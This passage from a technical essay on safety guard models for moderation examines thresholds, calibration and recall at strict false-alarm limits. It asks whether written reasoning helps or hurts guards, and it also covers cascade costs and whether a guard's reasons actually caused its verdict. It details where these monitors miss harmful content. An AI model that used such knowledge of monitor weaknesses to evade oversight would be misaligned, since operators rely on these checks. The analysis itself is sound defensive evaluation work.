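An operator running this test on a new policy will need many items to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose the reasoning version is 3 percentage points more accurate than the label-only version, and the two disagree on 8 percent of items. With 200 items, they would disagree on 16, with the reasoning version right on perhaps 11 and the label-only version on 5. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With 1,000 items, the same rates would give a split of 55 to 25, and one at least that uneven would happen by luck about once in a thousand tests.

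## Setting the threshold at which the guard raises an alarm

F1 and accuracy usually describe a guard at its default setting, but an operator can make the guard flag more or less. At strict settings, written reasoning can reduce recall far more than the small differences in F1 suggest.

### From a word to a score

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every word it could write next. When a guard is about to write "safe" or "unsafe", its logits for those two words give a score between 0 and 1:

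s = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)]

If the logit is 3.0 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", s is 0.82. The guard raises an alarm if s is at least the threshold t. At the default of t = 0.5, the guard picks the more likely word. At t = 0.9, it would let this message through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall.

A guard's score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82 percent of messages with that score are harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested, on 12 datasets, nine guards that output only a label, and found that guards were overconfident even without writing out any reasoning. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90 to 100 percent confidence. WildGuard had the smallest average gap between confidence and accuracy on prompts, at 14.4 percentage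 points.

An operator can still choose a threshold without treating the score as a probability. For example, they can score 10,000 harmless messages and set the threshold so that only the 100 highest-scoring ones are flagged, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The guard's recall at that rate is the share of harmful messages that score above the same threshold.

The harmless messages used to set the threshold have to resemble the product's own traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes thresholds that flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On harmless messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat, the same thresholds raised false alarms on 2.0 to 3.6 percent.

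Measuring the false alarm rate also takes enough harmless messages. With 10,000 messages, chance alone moves the count of 100 false alarms by about 10 either way, which is tolerable. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases for each category of harm. The service raised no false alarms in three categories, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as 3.2 percent. At that rate, if 1 percent of messages were harmful, only one alarm in five would be correct.

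Moving the threshold can't create distinctions that the guard never learned. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 4,000 items by severity and tuned a separate threshold for strict, moderate and loose moderation. Even with the tuned thresholds, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2 percent lower under the loose rules than under the strict ones. Training a guard only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe" does little to make it score a serious threat above a mild insult. Ding and colleagues trained their own guard to give a severity score from 0 to 100 and suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60.

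### Why the limit is often 1 percent or less

When nearly all messages are harmless, the false-positive rate is almost the same as the share of all traffic that the guard flags by mistake. A product that blocks flagged messages at a 5 percent rate turns away one legitimate request in twenty. If it sends them to human reviewers instead, the reviewers spend most of their time on harmless messages. (A guard that only passes messages to a second, more careful check can afford a higher rate.)

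Precision also falls as harmful messages become rarer:

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of messages that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a guard that catches every one of them at a 1 percent false-positive rate has a precision of only 9 percent. At 0.1 percent, its precision would be 50 percent.

F1 at the default threshold is a poor guide to recall when false alarms are capped. *Iris Content Guard* compares its guard with a DeepSeek model that has nearly the same F1 on requests, 88.5 against 88.8. When both thresholds are set to flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, the Iris guard catches 78.6 percent of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6 percent.

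### The same model with and without its reasoning

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how reasoning affects recall under strict limits on false alarms. It ran each model in two modes, one that writes reasoning before the verdict and one that gives the verdict at once. The models labelled prompts and responses as safe or unsafe on nine test sets. On six test sets for hallucination detection, they checked whether an answer agreed with the documents it was supposed to rely on.

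Their main safety guard was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data. For hallucinations they used Lynx, an existing detector, in 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. They also tested general models without further training: two sizes of Llama 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1).

To get a score without reasoning, they added the start of an answer to the prompt, up to where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. In reasoning mode, they let the model finish its reasoning first, then added the same text and read the same two probabilities. For models that reason by default, they turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section.

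They describe training only one safety guard, on examples that include reasoning, so both modes apparently use the same weights. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having the guard write out its reasoning when it runs. It doesn't show how a guard trained on labels alone would perform.

| Fine-tuned guard, average over nine safety sets | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
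| Accuracy at the default threshold | 76.9 | 80.6 |
| Recall at a 5% false-positive rate | 62.6 | 46.0 |
| Recall at 3% | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Recall at 1% | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Recall at 0.1% | 19.8 | 3.7 |

Reasoning made the guard more accurate overall, but with false alarms limited to 1 percent, it caught only about a third as many harmful items. On ToxicChat, the dataset closest to ordinary traffic, recall at that limit was 63.0 percent without reasoning and 27.3 percent with it.

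The gain in accuracy from reasoning may be partly due to the default threshold of 0.5. On the OpenAI Moderation set, accuracy was 66.6 percent without reasoning and 81.4 percent with it. But the guard ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one 95.0 percent of the time without reasoning and 92.1 percent with it. So it ranked the items better without reasoning, but the threshold separated them poorly. Moving the threshold might recover much of the lost accuracy without extra computation.

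Chegini and colleagues write that reasoning generally improves this ranking measure. Their tables support this for hallucinations, but on safety the measure fell for seven of the nine models.

### A million messages

Suppose a product receives a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and the fine-tuned guard performs as it did on the test sets.

| Setting | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Correct alarms (%) |
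|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, 1% limit | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8 |
| With reasoning, 1% limit | 138 | 9,990 | 1.4 |
| With reasoning, default threshold | 769 | about 152,800 | 0.5 |
| Without reasoning, 0.1% limit | 198 | 999 | 16.5 |
| With reasoning, 0.1% limit | 37 | 999 | 3.6 |

At the 1 percent limit, both modes raise the same number of false alarms, but the reasoning mode misses 262 more harmful messages. At its default threshold, the reasoning mode catches 769 harmful messages but flags more than one in seven harmless ones. If a reviewer needed a minute for each false alarm, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours at the 1 percent limit and about 2,550 hours at the default threshold.

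The numbers would differ in real use. Many harmless test items were deliberately made to look suspicious, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms at the same threshold. However, the reported recall is an average of separate figures for each test set, while an operator usually applies one threshold to everything.

Some of the test sets are also too small for such strict limits. Only 368 of the 446 XSTest responses are harmless, so a 1 percent limit allows at most three false alarms. With reasoning, the guard's recall on XSTest was 97.4 percent at the default threshold but 0.0 percent at the 1 percent limit, because a few harmless responses scored above all the harmful ones. Wrong labels also matter more at strict limits. If a few items labeled harmless are really harmful, a good guard will score them highly, which pushes the threshold up. Both modes were tested on the same labels,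 so wrong labels probably don't explain the gap between them, but they may make both recall figures too low.

### How confidence grows along the chain

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, more of them, including many of the errors, fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Extreme scores cause problems only when they are wrong. Suppose a guard gives 20 of 1,000 harmless messages a score of 0.99. If false alarms are limited to 1 percent of harmless messages, only 10 are allowed, so the threshold has to rise above 0.99, and the guard then misses every harmful message that scored 0.99 or less. If those 20 messages had scored 0.6 instead, a threshold of 0.7 would have avoided the false alarms and still caught most of the harmful messages.

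To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and read off the score the model would have given at that point. In one example from ToxicChat, a user makes a harmless request for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. Llama 3 8B's score for "unsafe" starts at 9 percent and drops to almost nothing as the model writes that the video could be educational. The score then climbs to 99 percent when the model writes that some viewers might be vulnerable to get-rich-quick schemes.

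The average score of harmless items that the models flagged rose in the same way. That is partly a result of how the researchers chose the items, since a flagged item has to end above 0.5. But these items ended near 1, well above what the selection required.

This is probably because once the model has written that a request exposes people to scams, "unsafe" is almost the only word that fits. The score then measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning was right.

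Rescaling the scores can't solve this because, as Na points out, recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the items. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the logits by a constant. It could lower a score of 0.99 to 0.80, but the items would stay in the same order.

### Does every model show the pattern?

Chegini and colleagues found that recall at the 1 percent limit was lower with reasoning in all 19 combinations of model and task they reported. These are the averages for safety, in percent.

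| Model | Accuracy, without / with reasoning | Recall at 1%, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 / 80.6 | 40.0 / 13.8 |
| Llama 3 1B | 54.5 / 65.8 | 21.7 / 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 / 77.7 | 31.8 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 / 78.9 | 33.5 / 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4 / 81.9 | 32.6 / 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 / 81.8 | 36.1 / 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 / 80.6 | 31.7 / 8.1 |
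| K2-Think | 81.7 / 82.4 | 39.8 / 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 81.9 / 80.2 | 39.9 / 22.3 |

The loss in recall from reasoning varies a lot. It is about two points for the untrained Llama 3 8B and for Qwen2.5 14B, which could easily be noise. Fine-tuning Llama on GuardReasoner's data made the loss much larger, lowering recall with reasoning from 29.5 to 13.8 percent while raising recall without reasoning from 31.8 to 40.0 percent. Reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy either, since the untrained Llama 3 8B and the DeepSeek model were less accurate with it.

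The pattern has some exceptions, although Chegini and colleagues write that it holds across all models and datasets. The untrained Llama 3 8B had higher recall with reasoning on four of the nine safety sets, and Qwen2.5 14B on three. The clearest exception is CovidQA, a set of medical questions for hallucination detection, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6 percent of the errors with reasoning and 26.6 percent without. Its false-positive rate with reasoning was only 2.4 percent at the default threshold, so there were few confident false positives to push the threshold up.

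At a looser false-positive limit of 15 percent, reasoning gave higher average recall for eight of the ten hallucination detectors. On safety, it didn't raise average recall for any model at any limit in the paper, and its best result was a tie for Qwen2.5 32B at 15 percent. Checking an answer against a document may benefit more from intermediate steps than recognizing harmful content does.

Na found a similar gap with different guards. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful items, about four times the 10.1 percent caught by the reasoning guard it was compared with, even though the two had nearly equal F1 scores. Because the guards have different base models, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from reasoning.

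### Recovering the lost recall

The simplest remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose a harmless and a harmful message both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.30 and 0.90 without it. The averages are about 0.65 and 0.95, so a threshold can separate them.

This worked well for hallucinations. The table shows recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate.

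| Model and task | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) | Average of both scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 51.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, hallucinations | 51.3 | 35.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, safety | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, safety | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |

On safety, averaging the two scores mostly brings recall back to what the model achieves without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues report no combined score for the fine-tuned guard, which had the most recall to regain. An operator who already runs the reasoning, perhaps because reviewers want explanations, can add the second score with little extra computation, since the model only has to read the input once more and doesn't generate more text. For an operator who only needs verdicts at a strict limit, the safety results give little reason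 to use reasoning.

Recall also depends on where the score comes from. Some developers ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but models tend to repeat a few numbers, so many items tie and no threshold can separate them. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, recall at the 1 percent limit was 30.6 percent with scores from the verdict token and 10.0 percent with stated confidence. With stated confidence, recall dropped to zero on five of the nine sets.

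When the guard reasons first, token scores lose nearly all their advantage over stated confidence, at 16.8 against 15.5 percent. On the OpenAI Moderation set, stated confidence even did much better, at 29.0 against 6.7 percent. Token scores are the safer choice overall, but mainly when the guard doesn't reason first.

For language models that grade other models' answers, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) recommends averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely grade. If a model gives grade 3 a probability of 0.6 and grade 5 a probability of 0.4, the weighted grade is 3.8, while the most likely grade is 3. The weighted grade was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When it was used, models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. These models were general-purpose judges, not guards, but a guard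 that grades severity could use the same calculation.

Changing the instructions helps only partly. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain, its recall with reasoning at the 1 percent limit on ToxicChat rose from 21.5 to 40.1 percent. K2-Think's recall rose from 35.9 to 55.0 percent. The mode without reasoning still did better overall. In the conference version, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) also had Llama 3 8B list arguments for both verdicts before choosing one. This raised its recall on AegisSafetyTest from 15.9 to about 21 percent, far below the 44.0 percent it reached without reasoning.

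Another idea is to sample several chains of thought for the same message and average their scores. In theory, the score an operator wants is

P(unsafe | X) = Σ_R P(R | X) · P(unsafe | X, R)

which takes every possible chain R into account, while a single run uses only one. If seven of ten chains ended at 0.99 and three at 0.01, the average would be about 0.70, and the guard's doubt would be visible again.

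However, the chains rarely disagree that much. Na sampled the reasoning repeatedly and took a majority vote, which changed the verdict on only 5.08 percent of inputs. Averaging doesn't help when a guard makes the same confident mistake in every chain, and generating ten chains takes ten times as much compute as generating one. It is plausible that sampling improves recall at a strict limit, but neither Na nor Chegini and colleagues measured this.

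All of these tests used general definitions of safety. The prompts that Chegini and colleagues print ask whether a text is safe or unsafe and contain no written policy. The best evidence for reasoning, however, comes from unfamiliar policies, where it might prevent enough mistakes to outweigh its overconfidence, as it did on CovidQA. An operator with a custom policy can check this by scoring the same labelled items with and without reasoning, then comparing recall at a false-positive rate the operator can accept. Any later change to the policy may shift the scores, so the operator should then measure the threshold again.

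## Deciding how much reasoning to pay for

Reasoning slows a guard model because each token it writes takes another pass through the model. Liu and colleagues measured the effect at 8 billion parameters. The version trained on labels alone wrote about 17 tokens per query and took 13.9 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner wrote 260 tokens and took 35.8 milliseconds.

So 15 times as many tokens took only 2.6 times as long, partly because both versions have to read the same input and partly because a graphics processor can work on many queries at once. A model of that size can't write 260 tokens in a row in 35.8 milliseconds, so the figure must be the total running time divided by the number of queries. It is a good measure of how much processor time each check uses, but not of how long a user waits.

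*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that a reasoning guard called ARBITER took 9.8 seconds on a single prompt. In batches of 50, the average fell to 0.66 seconds per prompt, but at that rate a whole batch takes about 33 seconds, so batching makes reasoning cheaper but people wait longer.

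Sreedhar and colleagues found that NVIDIA's guard model took 171 percent longer with full reasoning than with labels only, and 35 percent longer with a single sentence of reasoning. The single sentence was enough on standard tests, where reasoning is least needed, but it lost most of the benefit of reasoning on unfamiliar policies.

### When more effort lowers the score

In October 2026, Kazemi Rad and colleagues at Capital One ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at all three of its effort levels. The table's public sets are Aegis 2.0, HarmBench, WildGuardTest, SORRY-Bench and XSTest, and the custom policies come from Capital One's own test.

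| Reasoning effort | Output tokens | Seconds per item | Average F1, public sets | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 8.1 | 91.2 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 570 | 22.1 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| High | 1,600 | 63.0 | 82.8 | 77.7 |

Medium reasoning effort took nearly three times as long as low effort and did not improve the score. High effort took almost eight times as long and lowered the score by more than eight points, even on custom policies, where reasoning should help most.

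The drop may come from unfinished outputs. If a guard reaches a limit on output length before it gives a verdict, there is no label to score, and some evaluations, such as the one in *SingGuard*, count this as an error. Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report a length limit for the guards they compared or how many outputs had no verdict. If the finished outputs were as accurate as those at low effort, about 9 percent of outputs would have to be unfinished to explain the drop on the public sets.

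The HarmBench scores make this explanation plausible. The guard scored 100 at low and medium effort and 96 at high effort. If all the prompts were harmful, its misses rose from none to about 8 percent. It would be strange for longer reasoning to make openly harmful requests look innocent, but missing verdicts would cause the guard to miss more of them.

Long reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so unfinished outputs may be only part of the problem. An operator can check by counting the outputs that have no verdict, then comparing the finished ones with the low-effort verdicts on the same items. Scoring the finished outputs alone would make high effort look better than it is, because the guard is more likely to finish the easy items. Without that check, the results don't show that long reasoning damages the guard's judgment. Low effort is still the sensible default, because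 nothing in the test favored more reasoning.

The times depend heavily on the setup. This guard wrote only about 25 tokens per second on four A100 processors, and another server might be much faster, so the token counts are a better guide to what an operator would pay elsewhere.

### Sending only suspicious items to the reasoner

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing power to run easily on all of a platform's content. The fast classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner have high recall, so they pass on a good deal of harmless material to avoid missing harmful material. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some recent launches, which adds about 19 percent to the computing power used for everything else.

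The saving from a cascade is easy to calculate. Let c₁ be the cost of the fast check, c₂ the cost of the reasoner, and e the share of items that the fast check passes on. The average cost per item is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

If the fast check costs 1 per item, the reasoner costs 100, and the fast check sends 5 percent of items to the reasoner, the average cost per item, C, is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. Running the reasoner on every item would cost 100 per item.

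An item has to get through both stages before the system flags it, so total recall is

R = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the recall of the fast check and r₂ is the reasoner's recall on the harmful items it receives. With r₁ at 95 percent and r₂ at 90 percent, R is 85.5 percent. Here is the same cascade applied to a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, assuming that the reasoner wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless messages it receives.

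| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Go to the reasoner | 950 | 49,050 |
| End up flagged | 855 | 4,905 |

The fast check alone would have a precision of about 2 percent, and adding the reasoner raises it to 15 percent. Running the reasoner on a random 6 percent of messages would cost the same but catch only 54 of the harmful ones.

Improving the reasoner can't recover the 50 harmful messages that the fast check let through, and in practice the fast check may miss many more. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the Iris guard caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests, and the guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned caught 62.6 percent without reasoning. With either guard as the fast check, total recall would be 71 or 56 percent, respectively. Test items are often harder than ordinary traffic, but an operator who wants to catch more harmful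 messages would probably still do better to improve the fast check than the reasoner.

The operator can also pass on more items. Suppose that passing on 20 percent raised the fast check's recall to 99 percent. Total recall would rise from 85.5 to 89.1 percent, and the cost would rise from 6 to 21. This might be worth it when screening for bomb-making content, but probably not for spam.

Multiplying two published recall figures gives only a rough estimate of a cascade's recall, because it assumes that the guards' misses are unrelated. If the guards have recalls of 95 and 90 percent on the same messages, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 85 to 90 percent, depending on how far their misses overlap. False alarms are harder to predict, because the reasoner receives only the harmless messages that another model has flagged, and it will probably flag a larger share of these than of harmless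 messages in ordinary traffic. The operator therefore has to test the two stages together.

Adding more stages may not help. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) studied cascades of general language models on five benchmarks and found that long fixed chains did worse than the best pairs. A small router that picked a model before any of them answered beat the best cascade on four of the five datasets, apparently because a cascade always runs the cheap model first. That added cost matters less in moderation, where the first check can be very cheap. In the example, the first check accounts for 1 of the 6 units of cost, so even a free and perfect router would save only 17 percent.

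A cascade reduces the average computation per item, but the items that reach the reasoner still take just as long. In some cases, OpenAI therefore runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user gets the answer without waiting and the system can still step in if the check finds a problem. This doesn't save any computation. An asynchronous check is reasonable for a rude joke that the system can take down a few seconds later, but a poor choice for dangerous instructions that someone can copy at once, or for an agent about to delete a file.

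### One guard with several speeds

SingGuard combines both stages in one model. In fast mode, it outputs only the label and the category or rule behind it. In slow mode, it checks the active rules one by one before giving its final answer. In hybrid mode, it begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe" and computes its confidence in that word from the probabilities of both words. If that confidence reaches a threshold, it stops. Otherwise, it writes out its reasoning and gives a final answer, which can overrule the first word.

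If a guard model writes "unsafe" first, its reasoning may only justify that answer. To reduce this risk, *SingGuard* rewards the final answer during reinforcement learning but excludes the first word from the update. Training then favors outputs with correct final answers, including those in which the reasoning corrected a wrong first word.

The three modes performed as follows. The first score is accuracy when the policy changes, and the other two are average F1 on text.

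| Mode | Seconds per item | Changed policies (%) | Users' requests (%) | Model answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 | 71.95 | 87.40 | 87.70 |
| Hybrid | 0.67 | 73.83 | 87.64 | 87.56 |
| Slow | 7.28 | 74.15 | 87.90 | 86.96 |

On changed policies, hybrid mode achieves 85 percent of slow mode's gain over fast mode with less than 4 percent of the extra time. Switching from fast to hybrid adds about 13 seconds of processing for each additional correct verdict. Switching from hybrid to slow adds about 34 minutes for each one, and the two modes differ by only about six items out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. On model answers, slow mode was the least accurate.

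The average times suggest that hybrid mode wrote out its reasoning for only about one item in 25. If the timing test contained mostly familiar content, a product with an unusual policy would trigger reasoning more often and cost more to run.

A more serious weakness of hybrid mode is that the guard's confidence may be unreliable on content unlike its training data, as *SingGuard* concedes. Earlier tests of other guards found them overconfident even on standard test sets. A guard that learned to block every picture of a gun may be very confident when it blocks one on a site for sport shooters. It would then stop before reading the rule that permits the picture, even though reasoning should help in such cases. An operator could avoid this by requiring slow mode for any category whose rules have recently changed.

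### Rewarding reasoning that changes the verdict

Capital One's AdaGuard also has three modes, with reasoning always on, always off or automatic. In automatic mode, it decides separately for each rule in the policy whether to write out its reasoning. A question about a medicine might need careful reasoning under a rule on medical advice but none under a rule on hate speech.

To identify hard cases, Kazemi Rad and colleagues asked three models for 32 verdicts each on the same input and rule. They labeled the pair hard if any model gave its most common verdict less than 85 percent of the time. They then fine-tuned the guard on examples that contained reasoning only for the hard pairs. But the guard learned that skipping the reasoning was usually right, and it reasoned on only 0.4 percent of rules.

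Reinforcement learning restored the guard's reasoning. Whenever the guard reasoned about a rule, the training system had it judge the same rule again without reasoning, and the reward depended on both verdicts.

| With reasoning | Without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard pair | +1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy pair | +0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
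| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |
| Skipped | Right | +1.0 |
| Skipped | Wrong | −0.5 |

Suppose that on a hard pair the guard is right 60 percent of the time without reasoning and 80 percent of the time with it, and that its errors in the two modes are unrelated. Reasoning then corrects a wrong verdict in 32 percent of cases, agrees with a right one in 48, spoils a right one in 12 and leaves a wrong one in 8. The average reward for reasoning is

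0.32 × 1.5 + 0.48 × 1.0 − 0.12 × 1.25 − 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.75

compared with 0.60 × 1.0 − 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.40 for skipping. On an easy pair where the guard is right 98 percent of the time either way, reasoning earns about 0.77 and skipping earns 0.97. The guard therefore learns to reason only where it is likely to help.

Another model grades the written reasoning, and the grade raises or lowers the reward. A high grade can't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict or make unnecessary reasoning earn more than a correct direct answer. A separate reward penalizes skipping a hard pair.

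The comparison of verdicts reduced the computation the guard needed but did not make it more accurate. When the researchers trained a version without the comparison, it was soon reasoning about nearly every rule. The version with both the comparison and the quality grades reasoned about 37 percent of rules and was just as accurate, with an F1 of about 80 for individual rules.

Near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23 percent of the cases where the guard used it and made a correct one wrong in about 17 percent. On a second base model, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. The net gain is small, about 6 points on the first model and 2 on the second, because reasoning also spoils many correct verdicts. Some of these changes are random, since the guard might also change its answer if it judged the same rule twice without reasoning.

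The gains were largest on hard pairs, where turning on reasoning raised F1 by seven to nine points before reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning helps with difficult rules. However, the correct labels came from a language model that wrote out its reasoning, and AdaGuard was trained on the same model's explanations, which gives it an advantage on this test. A human reviewer mostly agreed with an automatic grader's decisions on a sample of 82 explanations, but that is a small check on 12,291 test items.

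| AdaGuard mode | Output tokens | Seconds per item | Average F1, public sets | F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 116 | 2.6 | 89.8 | 86.6 |
| Automatic | 669 | 7.5 | 90.8 | 88.2 |
| Reasoning on | 1,069 | 11.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 |

Automatic mode is clearly better than always reasoning, but it takes almost three times as long as no reasoning, for a gain of 1.6 points on custom policies. This is partly because it always begins with a general analysis of the input, even if it then skips the reasoning for every rule. SingGuard's hybrid mode can stop after one word, so it saves far more time.

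Using a better base model may also help more than carefully limiting how much the model reasons. Gemma 4 26B, a general model not trained specifically as a guard, scored 88.8 on the custom policies in 3.9 seconds per item, about half the time AdaGuard's automatic mode took. It needs much more memory, but it wrote only 121 tokens.

### Reasoning in hidden states

CoLaGuard replaces written reasoning with a few hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes for each token), which it computes one after another. Islam and colleagues went further with LR-Guard, which processes its hidden states all at once.

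ARBITER, LR-Guard's teacher, writes out the best innocent reading of a prompt, then the best harmful reading, then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard instead adds 32 placeholder tokens to the end of the prompt, eight for each reading and 16 for the comparison. Because these tokens are part of the input, the model can process them and the prompt in a single pass.

During training, one part of the loss pulls the hidden states at the placeholders towards the teacher's:

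L_align = Σ [1 − cos(hᵢ, zᵢ)]

Here hᵢ summarizes the teacher's hidden states while it writes stage i, and zᵢ summarizes LR-Guard's hidden states at the placeholders for that stage. The loss is 0 when the two point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. If the teacher reached the wrong verdict, training ignores its comparison and gives its two readings a quarter of their usual weight. Other parts of the loss train the guard to give the correct label and to produce hidden states from which a second component can rebuild the teacher's written reasoning.

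The rebuilding is optional and happens after the verdict. These are the times in milliseconds per prompt on one H100 processor.

| Output | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ARBITER, reasoning and full answer | 9,821 | 664 |
| LR-Guard, full answer and rebuilt reasoning | 2,800 | 145 |
| LR-Guard, full answer | 505 | 61 |
| LR-Guard, verdict only | 70 | 25 |

LR-Guard produces the full answer, including the phrases that make a prompt unsafe, 19.4 times as fast as ARBITER for single prompts and 10.9 times as fast in batches. Most of the time it still needs for a single prompt is spent writing those phrases. If reviewers wanted the rebuilt reasoning for one prompt in a hundred, the average time would rise from 505 to about 528 milliseconds.

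LR-Guard lost little accuracy by being faster. After training on WildGuard's data, it had an F1 of 88.9 on WildGuard's test prompts, compared with 89.1 for ARBITER. But WildGuard itself, which doesn't reason, also scored 88.9. LR-Guard's large speedup is relative to a guard that writes several paragraphs, and a label-only guard avoids writing them too.

Islam and colleagues showed that the hidden states affect the verdict. When they replaced the states at the placeholders with those from a prompt with the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. But the states could be carrying an early version of the label rather than anything like reasoning. Training the same base model on the same data with labels alone would show whether the placeholders improve the verdicts.

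### Models that read the policy and skip the reasoning

The strongest competitors to reasoning guards in 2026 may be decision models, Ponak and colleagues' term for models that score a fixed set of answers and write no text. PolicyLM, a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters, scores each category from 0 to 1. CoPE and Mistral's Shieldstral also judge content under a written policy without a long chain of thought. With such models, an operator can apply a new rule immediately without paying for reasoning.

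Ponak and colleagues explain that live chat has long relied on fixed classifiers because models that write text take seconds per check. The Capital One and SingGuard timings support this. Ponak and colleagues also say PolicyLM is as fast as a classifier and quick enough for live chat. This is effectively the vendor's own claim, because Musubi makes PolicyLM and published the accompanying guide to choosing safety models jointly with ROOST.

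The guide's advice is still useful. It recommends judging a model by its accuracy on the operator's own policy, its cost at the operator's scale, its speed, and how easily the operator can steer it when the policy changes. It also covers when a single model is better than a cascade. It warns about models so slow or expensive that a platform can review only a fraction of its content, a problem that is easy to overlook when comparing F1 scores.

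Outside companies have begun to test decision models. Bennett (2026), in *Decision model benchmark*, compared eight of them for Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The tests covered hallucination detection, grading model outputs and routing requests between agents, so they are only indirect evidence about moderation. Bennett also measured sensitivity to prompt wording, which matters for a guard because rephrasing a rule without changing its meaning shouldn't move scores across the threshold.

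Red Hat's test is closer to moderation. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compared a family of decision models called Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat was testing its own product, so it isn't a neutral judge either.

Guards that can run with or without reasoning give a better estimate of what an operator loses by skipping it. With reasoning turned off, AdaGuard lost 1.6 points of F1 on custom policies and SingGuard lost 2.2 points of accuracy on changed ones. DynaGuard lost nothing on Capital One's custom policies, scoring 79.6 without reasoning and 79.4 with it. All three guards were trained with reasoning, which may have improved their direct answers, so a guard trained without it could do worse. But many operators would accept a loss of about two points to check every message without delay.

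Decision models may also improve cascades. A first-stage classifier trained on fixed categories won't send the reasoner messages that break only a new rule. A decision model can read the same policy as the reasoner, so one edit updates both stages. The operator still has to measure how many violations of the new rule the first stage misses, because the decision model may not follow the policy correctly.

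## Checking whether the written reasons explain the verdict

Many operators would accept a slower guard if it explained why it blocked a message. Islam and colleagues call LR-Guard explainable, and Liu and colleagues list explainability among the main advantages of GuardReasoner. Explainability can mean that the written reasons sound plausible, that they entail the verdict, or that they caused it, and reasons can have one of these properties without the others.

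| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Plausibility: a reader finds the reasons believable | A guard flags "How do I kill a Python process?" because pythons are a protected species. |
| Entailment: the verdict follows from the reasons and the policy | A guard writes that a post reveals a stranger's home address, which the policy forbids, and answers "safe". |
| Cause: the verdict depended on the reasons | A guard flags a photo of a gun and cites the threat in its caption, but it would have flagged the photo with any caption. |

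A reader can judge at a glance whether the written reasons are plausible, and can check whether the verdict follows from them by comparing them with the policy and the verdict. Testing whether the reasons caused the verdict requires an experiment, because a guard model can write a sound argument for a verdict it would have given anyway.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict?

Na argues that reasoning guards mostly justify a verdict they have already reached. Let Y₀ be the verdict the guard would give from the input alone and Y the verdict it gives after reasoning. If

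P(Y = Y₀) ≥ 1 − ε

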